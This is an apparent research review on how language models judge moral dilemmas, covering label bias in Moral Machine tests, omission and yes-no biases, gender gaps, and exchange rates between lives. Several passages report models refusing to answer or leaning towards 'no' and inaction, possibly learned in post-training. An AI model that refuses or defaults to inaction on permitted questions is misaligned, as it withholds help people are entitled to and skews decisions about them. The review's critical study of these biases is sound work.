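Like people, most of the larger models favoured sparing humans and larger groups, often more strongly. People chose humans over pets about 80% of the time, and GPT-4 did so more than 95% of the time. GPT-4o favoured the young less than people did, and several models reversed the human preferences for fit and high-status people. The same model can amplify one human preference and reverse another, and models from the same company can differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians by about 0.5, while Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers.

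Some of the exaggeration comes from models being too sure of their answers. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) reports that adding randomness inside the models as they answered Moral Machine dilemmas brought their choices significantly closer to people's. This would be expected where a model's preference is 0.9 and people's is 0.6, because noise pulls the preference towards zero. Noise alone would not strengthen a weak preference for the young or reverse a preference that runs opposite to people's.

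bin Ahmad and Takemoto generally treat closeness to people as a sign of better moral judgment. That is doubtful for age. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. By that standard the right AMCE for age is zero, and GPT-4o's 0.2 is better than people's 0.5.

The worldwide average is also only a rough guide to preferences in any particular country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* turned the dilemmas into questions about whom a robot should help first, and put them to four older models in the languages of the United States, Mexico, China and Japan. The models matched the known differences between countries nearly twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. Showing them contrasting examples from different cultures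 improved the match most consistently, while asking them to reason sometimes worsened it.

### Distance from people, model size and reasoning

A model with nine AMCEs needs some overall measure of how much it resembles people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, treats the nine figures as the coordinates of a point and measures the straight-line distance to the human point:

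D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* is the model's AMCE for an attribute and *h* is the human one. Suppose there were only two attributes, age and sex. If the model's AMCEs were 0.2 for age and 0.5 for sex, and the human ones were 0.5 and 0.1, the distance between them would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The measure ignores direction, so a preference stronger than the human one counts the same as one weaker by the same amount.

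Takemoto tested 75 model configurations, almost all released in 2024 and 2025, on 10,000 dilemmas. Models that reasoned before answering got only the first 5,000, because they take longer. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each tenfold increase in size, the distance between the models' preferences and people's fell by about 21%. Size accounted for half of the variation in this distance between models, though Takemoto relied on outside estimates of size for the GPT and Claude models. When Takemoto controlled for size, newer models were no closer to people than older ones.

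Random answers provide a baseline for these distances. A model that answered at random would have an AMCE of zero for every attribute, so its distance from people would be the length of the human vector, about 1.1 to 1.2 with the rounded human figures. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's results, GPT-4 has a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, clearly closer to people than random answers would be. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, is about as far from people as random answers, and two small Gemma 2 models are farther away, at about 2.0. In the scaling study's simplest estimate, a model with one billion parameters has a distance of about 1.4, and models get closer to people than random answers would be only at somewhere between 5 and 8 billion parameters.

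Reasoning reduced the distance between models' decisions and people's most for small models. If size is measured in billions of parameters, as the estimates imply, reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion, with no benefit left by about 500 billion. In the kidney cases, reasoning moved models' decisions away from people's, mostly towards random allocation, which is not an option in the car dilemmas.

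Takemoto concludes that human-like moral judgment emerges as models grow. Oddly, though, the small models' choices are further from people's than random choices would be. Either these models have strong preferences that people do not share, or something in the test makes it look as if they do.

### When the label decides the answer

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a likely cause. They re-examined Takemoto's first study of this kind (2024), whose method both later papers follow. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the small model Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. This almost entirely reversed its measured preferences, although the dilemmas were the same.

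In a balanced test, a model that always picks the same label shows no preferences, because each group appears equally often under each label. The 2024 dilemmas were not balanced. In those about sex, answering "Case 2" spared the women 6,249 times out of 8,375 and the men only 2,126 times. A model that answered "Case 2" every time, without regard to the content, would have a gender AMCE of (6,249 − 2,126) / 8,375 = 0.49. The same sum with Oh and Demberg's other counts gives:

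| Preference for sparing | People | A model that always answers "Case 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Younger over older people | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The larger group | 0.6 to 0.7 | −0.50 |
| Higher over lower status | 0.3 | −0.50 |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.2 | −0.49 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.49 |

A model with a habit of answering "Case 2" would match people almost perfectly on age. It would also exaggerate the preference for women and reverse those for status and fitness, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto report for Claude 3 Opus. The habit cannot fully explain that model's results, since it would also produce a preference for saving fewer lives, which few of the larger models show. The two small Gemma 2 models may simply have been answering "Case 2", since they show a preference for saving fewer lives (−0.4), a human-like preference for humans over pets, and no preference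 about the law, for which the dilemmas happened to be balanced.

The problem is even worse for passengers and pedestrians. In the 2024 dilemmas, each of these groups always appeared under the same label, so a model that always chose the same label would have an AMCE of 1 or −1. Gemini 1.5 Flash's AMCE went from −0.7 in one version to 0.7 in the next. This change may reflect a stronger preference for pedestrians, or only a switch in which label the model tended to choose.

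Oh and Demberg then balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. The larger ones still had clear preferences on several attributes, though often quite different from those in the 2024 study. GPT-4 still showed some label bias, choosing "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33%. Balancing stops label bias from creating false preferences, but the bias still makes real ones look weaker. If a model shared a human preference with an AMCE of 0.6 but answered by label in a third of the dilemmas, its measured AMCE would fall to 0.4, and its preference would wrongly appear weaker than the human one.

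### How unstable the answers are

Llama 3.1 70B was the largest model whose prompts Oh and Demberg varied. It changed about 19% of its answers when they swapped the two outcomes and 20% when they used letters as labels. It changed 37% when they printed "Case 2" before "Case 1", an order that was probably rare in its training data. Only 12.6% of its answers stayed the same across all 16 versions of the prompt. But when one of the two outcomes killed nobody, it chose correctly over 99% of the time with the "Case" labels, so it could follow the task.

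Oh and Demberg conclude that models are incapable of moral reasoning in such dilemmas. Their own results for single attributes support something narrower. They took dilemmas that differed in only one attribute and counted how often Llama 3.1 70B failed to give the same answer to three versions of the prompt:

| Attribute that differs | Share of dilemmas with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
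| Number | 22% |
| Social status | 45% |
| Fitness | 59% |
| Age | 59% |
| Sex | 70% |

Oh and Demberg treat a rate near 50% as guessing, but guessing would give 75%, because three coin tosses all agree only a quarter of the time. The model's preferences for humans and for larger groups are therefore fairly robust, while its choices between the sexes are close to guesswork.

A model that answers inconsistently may also still be able to weigh the two sides. A person who barely prefers one group may well answer differently on another day, and a model with no preference between the sexes should be inconsistent. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would probably have changed if they had repeated the identical question. They do not report a baseline rate for such changes. That rate can be high, as some models in the triage results often gave different ratings to the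 same text.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that changes in wording and order can also affect people. The Moral Machine placed each outcome on the left or right of the screen at random to guard against this, and Awad and colleagues found that the position made little difference to their estimates.

### Whether later studies have dealt with the objection

Two later studies use Takemoto's method. One, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, came out a month after Oh and Demberg's paper. It reuses the original prompts and describes no check on order or labels. The other, the 2026 scaling study, cites Oh and Demberg but gives every model the same prompt, and refers to the 2024 paper for how it generated the dilemmas. Takemoto expects other prompts to change the size of the effects but not their direction.

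If the dilemmas were still unbalanced, the scaling trend would partly measure reading ability. Small models often choose an option by its label, which in an unbalanced test can put their answers further from people's than random choice would. Larger models pay more attention to the content, so their answers are closer to people's. Reasoning might help small models for the same reason. Takemoto could test this by repeating the analysis with balanced dilemmas and both sets of labels.

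Other researchers have at least varied the order of the options. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) swapped the two options in similar dilemmas and found that most models almost always kept their answer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked models in 2026 which of two wrongs is worse. It presented every pair in both orders, which it calls standard practice, but did not test most other changes to the prompt. Varying the order does not show whether the preferences would hold if the labels changed, and changing the labels altered a fifth of Llama 3.1 70B's answers.

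### Women and men in the path of the car

People's preference for sparing women is weak. An AMCE of 0.1 means they spared the women in about 55% of the dilemmas and the men in 45%. The two sides were otherwise alike, with a female doctor facing a male doctor and a girl facing a boy. Male and female visitors both favoured women, but the preference was stronger among female visitors, so a sample with equal numbers of each would probably show a slightly larger preference. The preference appeared in nearly all countries and was stronger where women had better health and survival relative to men.

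Many of the older models seem to show this preference more strongly than people do. Claude 3 Opus's AMCE of 0.7 would mean sparing the women 85% of the time, and GPT-4's 0.4 would mean 70%. (bin Ahmad and Takemoto once give the human figure as 0.3, apparently by mistake, but both models exceed even that.) Updates sometimes weakened the preference. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.5 in March 2023 to 0.2 in January 2024, and GPT-4o matched people at 0.1. Several small Llama models favoured men.

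The label problem makes these sizes unreliable, since a habit of answering "Case 2" could by itself produce a preference for women of almost 0.5. But it probably did not create the whole pattern. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* tested 19 models, and Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) report in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* that those that differed most from people had an exaggerated tendency to protect women. Most of the 19 models kept their answers when the options were swapped, so position is unlikely to explain the result.

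### Harming a woman or a man to prevent a catastrophe

In 2024 Fulgu and Capraro found that three OpenAI models rated it more acceptable to abuse a man than a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models made no such distinction for torture. Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the experiment with ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They asked each model each version of the question 50 times, and the model rated its agreement that the act was acceptable from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for the seven models whose answers varied.

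| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

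Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered "strongly disagree" every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered "strongly agree" every time, whatever the act and the victim. Six of the other seven models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. The exception, Mistral Small 4, showed a significant difference only for torture. Across all ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that the gap is larger for abuse because people associate the word with violence against women. GPT-5.5 does not fit this explanation well, since its gap for torture was over 4 points too.

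The study has no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models amplify, reproduce or reduce a human bias. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016), in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in a dilemma about pushing someone off a footbridge. The models' bias therefore has the same direction as one found in people, but the sizes cannot be compared because the footbridge experiment used a different dilemma and measure. People asked about a nuclear apocalypse might show a gap of half a point, or one as large as GPT-5.5's.

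The models gave a single rating instead of choosing between two labelled cases, so the imbalance in the car dilemmas could not arise here. But each average comes from 50 answers to one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rating dropped from 7.00 to 1.48 when "torture" became "abuse" and the victim was a woman, and another word for the same act might have changed the rating again. Bolzoni and Capraro acknowledge that they tested only one framing, in English.

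The averages also leave out refusals. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. If each refusal counted as "strongly disagree", its average for abusing a woman would fall from 4.79 to about 3.6, and the gap between the averages for women and men would grow from 0.27 points to about 1.5.

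## Acting or standing by: a bias stronger in models than in people

In the self-driving car dilemmas, many people feel that swerving is worse than staying on course, even when the number of deaths is the same. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm through inaction less severely than equal harm through action. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, replicated a classic demonstration of it with 313 people. A second bias, *yes-no bias*, concerns only the wording of the question. The decision changes when someone asks the opposite question about the same choice.

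Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested people and models for both biases on the same dilemmas. The models, now out of date, were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

### One dilemma in four versions

The two biases are easy to confuse, because a person who answers "no" to "Will you do this?" is also choosing to do nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a dilemma that can separate them. Your roommate has a serious problem, and you have an important call. Either you are already on the call and helping means leaving it, or you are sitting with your roommate before the call begins and helping means staying where you are. The table shows how three imaginary respondents would answer.

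| Where you are | Question | Always helps | Always does nothing new | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Yes | No (stays on the call) | No (stays on the call) |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | No | Yes (stays on the call) | No (helps) |
| With your roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No (helps) | No (helps) |
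| With your roommate | Do you stay and help rather than join the call? | Yes | Yes (helps) | No (joins the call) |

The second respondent has an extreme omission bias, and the third has an extreme yes-no bias. They give the same answers in the first and third rows, so researchers could not tell them apart using only those two questions.

Yes-no bias is a mistake on any moral view, because the two questions in each situation offer the same choice. Whether omission bias is a mistake is debatable, since many philosophers hold that killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

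### Altruism that requires no action

In the first study, 285 people from a representative American sample and the four models answered 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective-action problems, which set a person's own interest against the good of the group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

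In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so stricter rule-following cannot explain the whole difference.

In the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but 404 Media reports that this depended on whether altruism required action. People chose the altruistic option about half the time in either case. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

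If problems where altruism required acting were as common as those where it required doing nothing, the models made the altruistic choice in about (50 + 99) / 2 = 75% of cases. They also chose inaction in about 75%, because they did nothing in half of the first kind and nearly all of the second. By these rounded figures, the models preferred inaction as strongly as altruism, while people had neither preference. A firm that wanted a generous assistant could rely on these models only when the generous choice was to do nothing.

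### Saying "no" to both questions

The second study, with 474 new participants, used several logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people. Most models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their decision or advice. People's answers depended much less on the wording.

The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models again showed both biases. According to 404 Media, the yes-no bias was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, or about two to seven times as large.

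Cheung and colleagues say people do not have this bias, though the human figure is not quite zero and Dolan notes that the wording influenced people somewhat. The models amplify a human tendency if the 4.6 points reflect a real inclination to say "no", and have a bias of their own if the points are due to chance. The evidence for this comparison is better than for most in this field, because people and models faced the same choices and two of the three studies had preregistered analysis plans. The people were only answering a survey, but this matters less for a model that gives advice than for one compared with recruiters filling real vacancies.

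### Three versions of Llama 3.1

In a final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The first was the *base model*, which had learned only to predict text. The second was the assistant that Meta made from it through post-training. The third was Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the assistant showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

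The base model and the assistant learned from the same original text, so that text alone cannot explain the difference between them. Centaur, a second control, also received further training but did not develop the biases, so the cause must be something that the assistant's further training contained or rewarded.

In Dolan's article, Maier says that asking people how much they like a model's answers, a common way to train assistants, is not enough to detect such faults. In the roommate dilemma, for example, one rater might see "No, don't leave the call" and find it prudent, while another sees "No, don't stay on the call" and finds it kind. Both answers could earn a high rating without either rater knowing that the model had contradicted itself.

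The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Meta's assistant learned from both example conversations and ratings, and either could have taught it that refusing is safe. The base model may also have appeared free of both biases because it answered almost at random, which would make it say "yes" half the time and choose action half the time. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that its answers depended on what was at stake in each dilemma.

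Testing one family of models also can't show how other companies' training affects their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of the other three models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on them. Other faults may have other origins. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found a gap between how models in the OLMo-3 family judge and how they act, even before post-training.

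### Whether newer models still do it

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for permission, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets it die in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and "yes" to both as action bias.

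| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each family, the larger model answers "no" to both questions less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash tends to favor acting, so a preference for inaction is not universal. But most of these models are old, even though the study dates from October 2026.

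The test also can't separate omission bias from yes-no bias, because "no" means inaction in every question. It uses only the first and third rows of the roommate table, where the respondent who always chooses inaction and the one who always says "no" give the same answers. The percentages in the "No" column could therefore come from either bias.

These results are for unusually hard dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 usable pairs of questions from five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only the 218 pairs where at least two standpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On those, the models said "no" to both questions 30% of the time on average, compared with 12% on a sample of the rejected pairs. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so the human rate on these hard cases could be higher or lower than the models'.

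The models said "no" to both questions less often when given simple instructions to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle and then apply it. Asking a model to answer and then argue against its answer made it say "no" to both more often, perhaps because it had already committed to "no". Some of the improvement came from models switching to "yes" for both questions, which is just as inconsistent.

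There is better evidence about yes-no bias in newer models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 20 dilemmas, nearly all with the original story text from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed that action.

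Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the option with the better overall consequences 91 percentage points less often when this required a "yes" than when it required a "no". It answered "no" to almost every question. Huang attributes 70 of these points to a preference for the word "no" and 21 to a preference for whichever answer came second. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain. Reasoning reduced the bias by about 70 points. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias even without reasoning.

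GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased too, until Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied their meaning and order. It then leaned 42 points towards the answer meaning "yes", whether the question was about approving or opposing. But when Huang reworded the questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues, the lean shrank to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

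Yes-no bias therefore persists in some later models, but its size and even its direction depend on the model, its settings and the form of the question. The 91 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 should not be compared with the 4.6 points for people, because people answered differently worded questions.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) seems to offer independent support for a "no" bias. Braun asked five older models questions about legal texts, such as whether they agreed that a clause was valid and whether they disagreed. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, but Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement.

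Braun's own counts show four of the five models leaning towards "yes", as people do. A consistent respondent says "no" to either the "agree" or the "disagree" version of each question, and so to half of them overall. GPT-4o said "no" to 1,977 of the 3,394 "agree" questions and 1,476 of the 3,394 "disagree" questions, which is 51%. The other four models said "no" only 35% to 40% of the time. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing each "no" with the second option in a neutral version of the question, although saying "no" to a "disagree" question means choosing the first option. The "no" bias in moral dilemmas may not extend to other subjects.

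### Evidence that models are more utilitarian than people

Other researchers have found models more willing to act for the greater good, even when that means breaking a moral rule. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) posed two classic dilemmas 1,000 times each to two OpenAI models from 2024. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge.

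| Answer "yes" | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Push the man | 0% | 40.1% |

o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, also refused to respond to a third of the footbridge questions. When it did respond, it said "yes" 60% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues compare GPT-4o's divided answers about the lever with those that people give in surveys, so o1-mini looks much more utilitarian than people as well.

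In both dilemmas, however, the utilitarian choice is also the active one, a problem that *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* describes in research on people. In these prompts, the utilitarian choice is also the "yes" answer. o1-mini may give more weight to the number of deaths, be more inclined to act, or be less prone to answering "no". The last is plausible given how much reasoning reduced that tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both prompts also began by telling the model that it knew the dilemma, which may have led it to repeat a familiar answer.

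Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of cases in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* and found a mixed pattern. They gave ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had answered in earlier studies. In one, a hospital director could take his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models approved, as did 55.5% of people. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge, but about 36% of people who read that dilemma in Persian or English were willing to.

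In a similar ventilator case, the models rated doing nothing at 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale of morality, about as harshly as most people did. This suggests that models don't strongly prefer inaction in every case, though each result seems to rest on a single answer per model. A model may lean towards inaction when a dilemma is evenly balanced and still act when five lives depend on it. Discussion may also affect a model's choice, since *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models give more utilitarian answers when they deliberate in groups.

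### How the wording of a request decides who gets help

Suppose a housing office asks a model to judge 1,000 families whose claims are so evenly balanced that an unbiased model would support half of them. A model with the largest yes-no bias in the Reddit dilemmas, 33.7 points, would say "no" about 67% of the time. If the office asks "Should this family get the flat?", about 330 families get one. If it asks "Should we turn this family down?", about 670 families get one. With the human bias of 4.6 points, the numbers would be 477 and 523.

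An office may naturally ask whether to grant help to a new applicant, but whether to withdraw it from someone who already receives it. A model that leans towards "no" would then favour existing recipients, and omission bias would have the same effect. Lee and colleagues describe a medical example in which a model recommends letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled, but not arranging the same operation for the same patient.

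This can produce a gap between groups even if the model has no information about the groups. Suppose 80% of one ethnic group's cases are renewals and 40% of another's are, because the second group arrived in the city more recently. With the percentages above, the model would support about 60% of the first group and 47% of the second. As with the stigmatizing medical notes, an audit that changed only the name would find no bias.

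The office could ask both questions and send contradictory answers to a member of staff. It could also let the model state its decision in its own words. When Huang did this, the models took a clear position 97.5% of the time, and two other models that classified the answers almost always agreed on what it was. But neither method would reveal omission bias, since a model can consistently favour whoever already has the flat. To detect that, the office would have to give the model the same two families twice, swapping which one already lives in the flat.

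## Exchange rates between lives and the missing human comparison

The self-driving car dilemmas measure how often a model saves one group rather than another. Researchers can also vary the number of people on each side until the model chooses each side equally often. If a model is as likely to save ten Italians as five Brazilians, its choices imply that one Brazilian life is worth two Italian ones. This ratio is the *exchange rate between lives*.

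*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Critics have since shown that the size of such figures depends heavily on how the researcher asks the question. No one knows how people would answer the same questions, so it is hard to say whether the model's preferences are stronger than people's, weaker or opposite.

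### From paired choices to a number of lives

Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two options at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, "A" or "B". One option might be that 600 people from one country survive a terminal illness, and the other that 500 people from another country do. The researchers presented each pair of options in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position.

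From the answers they estimated a *utility* for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They assumed that the utility varies from one answer to the next, with an average of μ and a spread of σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

Φ turns the gap between the two utilities, measured in units of their combined spread, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one unit gives 84%.

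Next, they fitted a curve for each country that gives the utility of saving *N* lives there:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The slope *a* measures how strongly the model's utility depends on the number of lives, and *b* is the utility of saving one person from that country. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from one life to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

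Suppose that *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, *b* is 1 for Japan and 0 for the United States, and the combined spread is 1. Saving ten Japanese people has a utility of ln 10 + 1 = 3.3. Saving *N* Americans has the same utility when ln *N* = 3.3, so *N* is about 27. The exchange rate is therefore 2.7 American lives per Japanese life.

When both countries have the same slope, the exchange rate is *e* to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. It can therefore be high for two reasons, as these invented models show:

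| | Slope *a* | Chooses ten Japanese over ten Americans | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 84% | 1.6 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Model 3 | 0.5 | 84% | 7.4 |

All three models have the same preference between groups of equal size. Model 3 has the highest exchange rate only because it is least sensitive to how many people each option saves. A rate of ten to one may come from a strong preference between countries, or from a moderate preference in a model that is not very sensitive to the number of people saved.

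### Countries, races and sexes

GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It valued a life in Nigeria about 20 times as much as one in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

A model can evidently rate a country poorly and still choose to save its people, perhaps because it associates poorer countries with greater need. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Kerche and colleagues in which a smaller version of GPT-4o compared places on many other traits. The smaller model systematically favoured richer, Western places, and GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers.

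A pseudonymous blogger later used a similar method to estimate exchange rates by race for models from 2025:

| Model | White lives per Black life | White lives per South Asian life |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | about 1 | about 1 |

The models also favoured women over men, though usually by much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two thirds of a woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Grok 4 Fast valued the sexes about equally, as it did the races.

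These rates are hard to reconcile with how the same models make other decisions. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants over White ones by only 0.7 percentage points. Lives and job interviews are different things, but a model that really valued one Black life as much as 12 White ones would probably favour Black applicants by more than that.

Another of the blogger's results suggests that the models respond partly to the tone of a label. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued an "undocumented immigrant" over 40 times as much as a native-born American, but it ranked an "illegal alien" second from last. The two terms describe largely the same people, so a measure of how much the model values their lives should give them similar scores. Some of the differences by race and sex could also come from the tone of the labels.

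### When the question states who dies

Another pseudonymous critic reran the country experiment with the researchers' code and then rewrote the question. Each original option mentioned only the people who survived in one of the two countries. The rewritten options also stated that the other group would die. If the model had already been treating the question as a choice between the two groups, this addition should not have changed its answers.

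| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original question | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the three countries stayed the same, but the ratio between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to 2. (Even with the original question, the critic got 6.2 American lives per Japanese life where the paper has roughly ten.)

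The critic suggests that the model may have treated the options as two pieces of news and chosen the more welcome one. News can be welcome or unwelcome for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. For example, news that an American survived malaria also reveals that somebody in the United States caught it, which could mean an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria would not be surprising. Someone who valued both lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news.

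Mazeika replied that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the malaria problem does not arise, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" made little difference to the results. He also said the researchers meant the options as news about the world, to be judged against a normal state of affairs. An option that also mentions the other group's deaths describes a different state of the world, so he would not expect it to have the same utility.

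The point about terminal illness fairly answers the malaria example, but it doesn't explain why the gaps shrank so much when the question stated who would die. The second reply also weakens the paper's claim that the model is "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the model was judging news, it wasn't choosing between the groups, since nobody told it that saving one meant losing the other.

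Mazeika also conceded that the models do not have a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. The effect of reasoning matters in practice because a hospital or relief agency that used a model for such a decision would probably let it reason.

A third critic listed behaviors that a reader might expect from the phrase "ten American lives for one Japanese life." GPT-4o might give military advice that sacrificed Americans to save fewer Japanese, rate charities by that ratio, or accept more deaths among American employees than Japanese ones if it ran a company. Researchers could test each of these in a simulation, but questionnaire answers are only weak evidence for any of them. Mazeika replied that the preferences are still worrying, just as it would be worrying if a person professed hatred of another country but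 never acted on it.

### A neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether GPT-4o would still rank the 11 countries if it could decline to. They had it compare every pair of countries on a four-point scale, where each point favoured one country or the other, and on a five-point scale, which added a midpoint labelled "No preference". Its answers again favoured some countries' people over others on the four-point scale, but it chose the midpoint in every comparison on the five-point scale.

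Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values come largely from the format of the question. But a forced choice does not by itself create a preference for one country. As Mazeika pointed out in his replies, an indifferent model would pick at random or always pick the same letter. In either case, each country would be chosen 50% of the time when averaged over both orders, giving an exchange rate of 1. GPT-4o must have had some inclination towards certain countries that it did not express when it had another option.

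People behave in much the same way. In an experiment on self-driving cars, 87.7% of participants saved the women when forced to choose between women and men, but 97.9% preferred to treat the two equally when they could. (The Moral Machine's visitors favoured women much less, so even the forced answer varies widely between studies.) The coin flips between kidney patients also seem to have masked slight preferences. GPT-4o's switch to "No preference" is therefore not evidence that its values are less coherent than people's.

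Which format is more informative depends on the decision. The five-point scale better fits a relief agency that can split a shipment of medicine equally, while the forced choice better fits one with a single helicopter for two villages, although that agency could still draw lots. Khan and colleagues tested only one model, now outdated, so newer models might use the neutral option less consistently.

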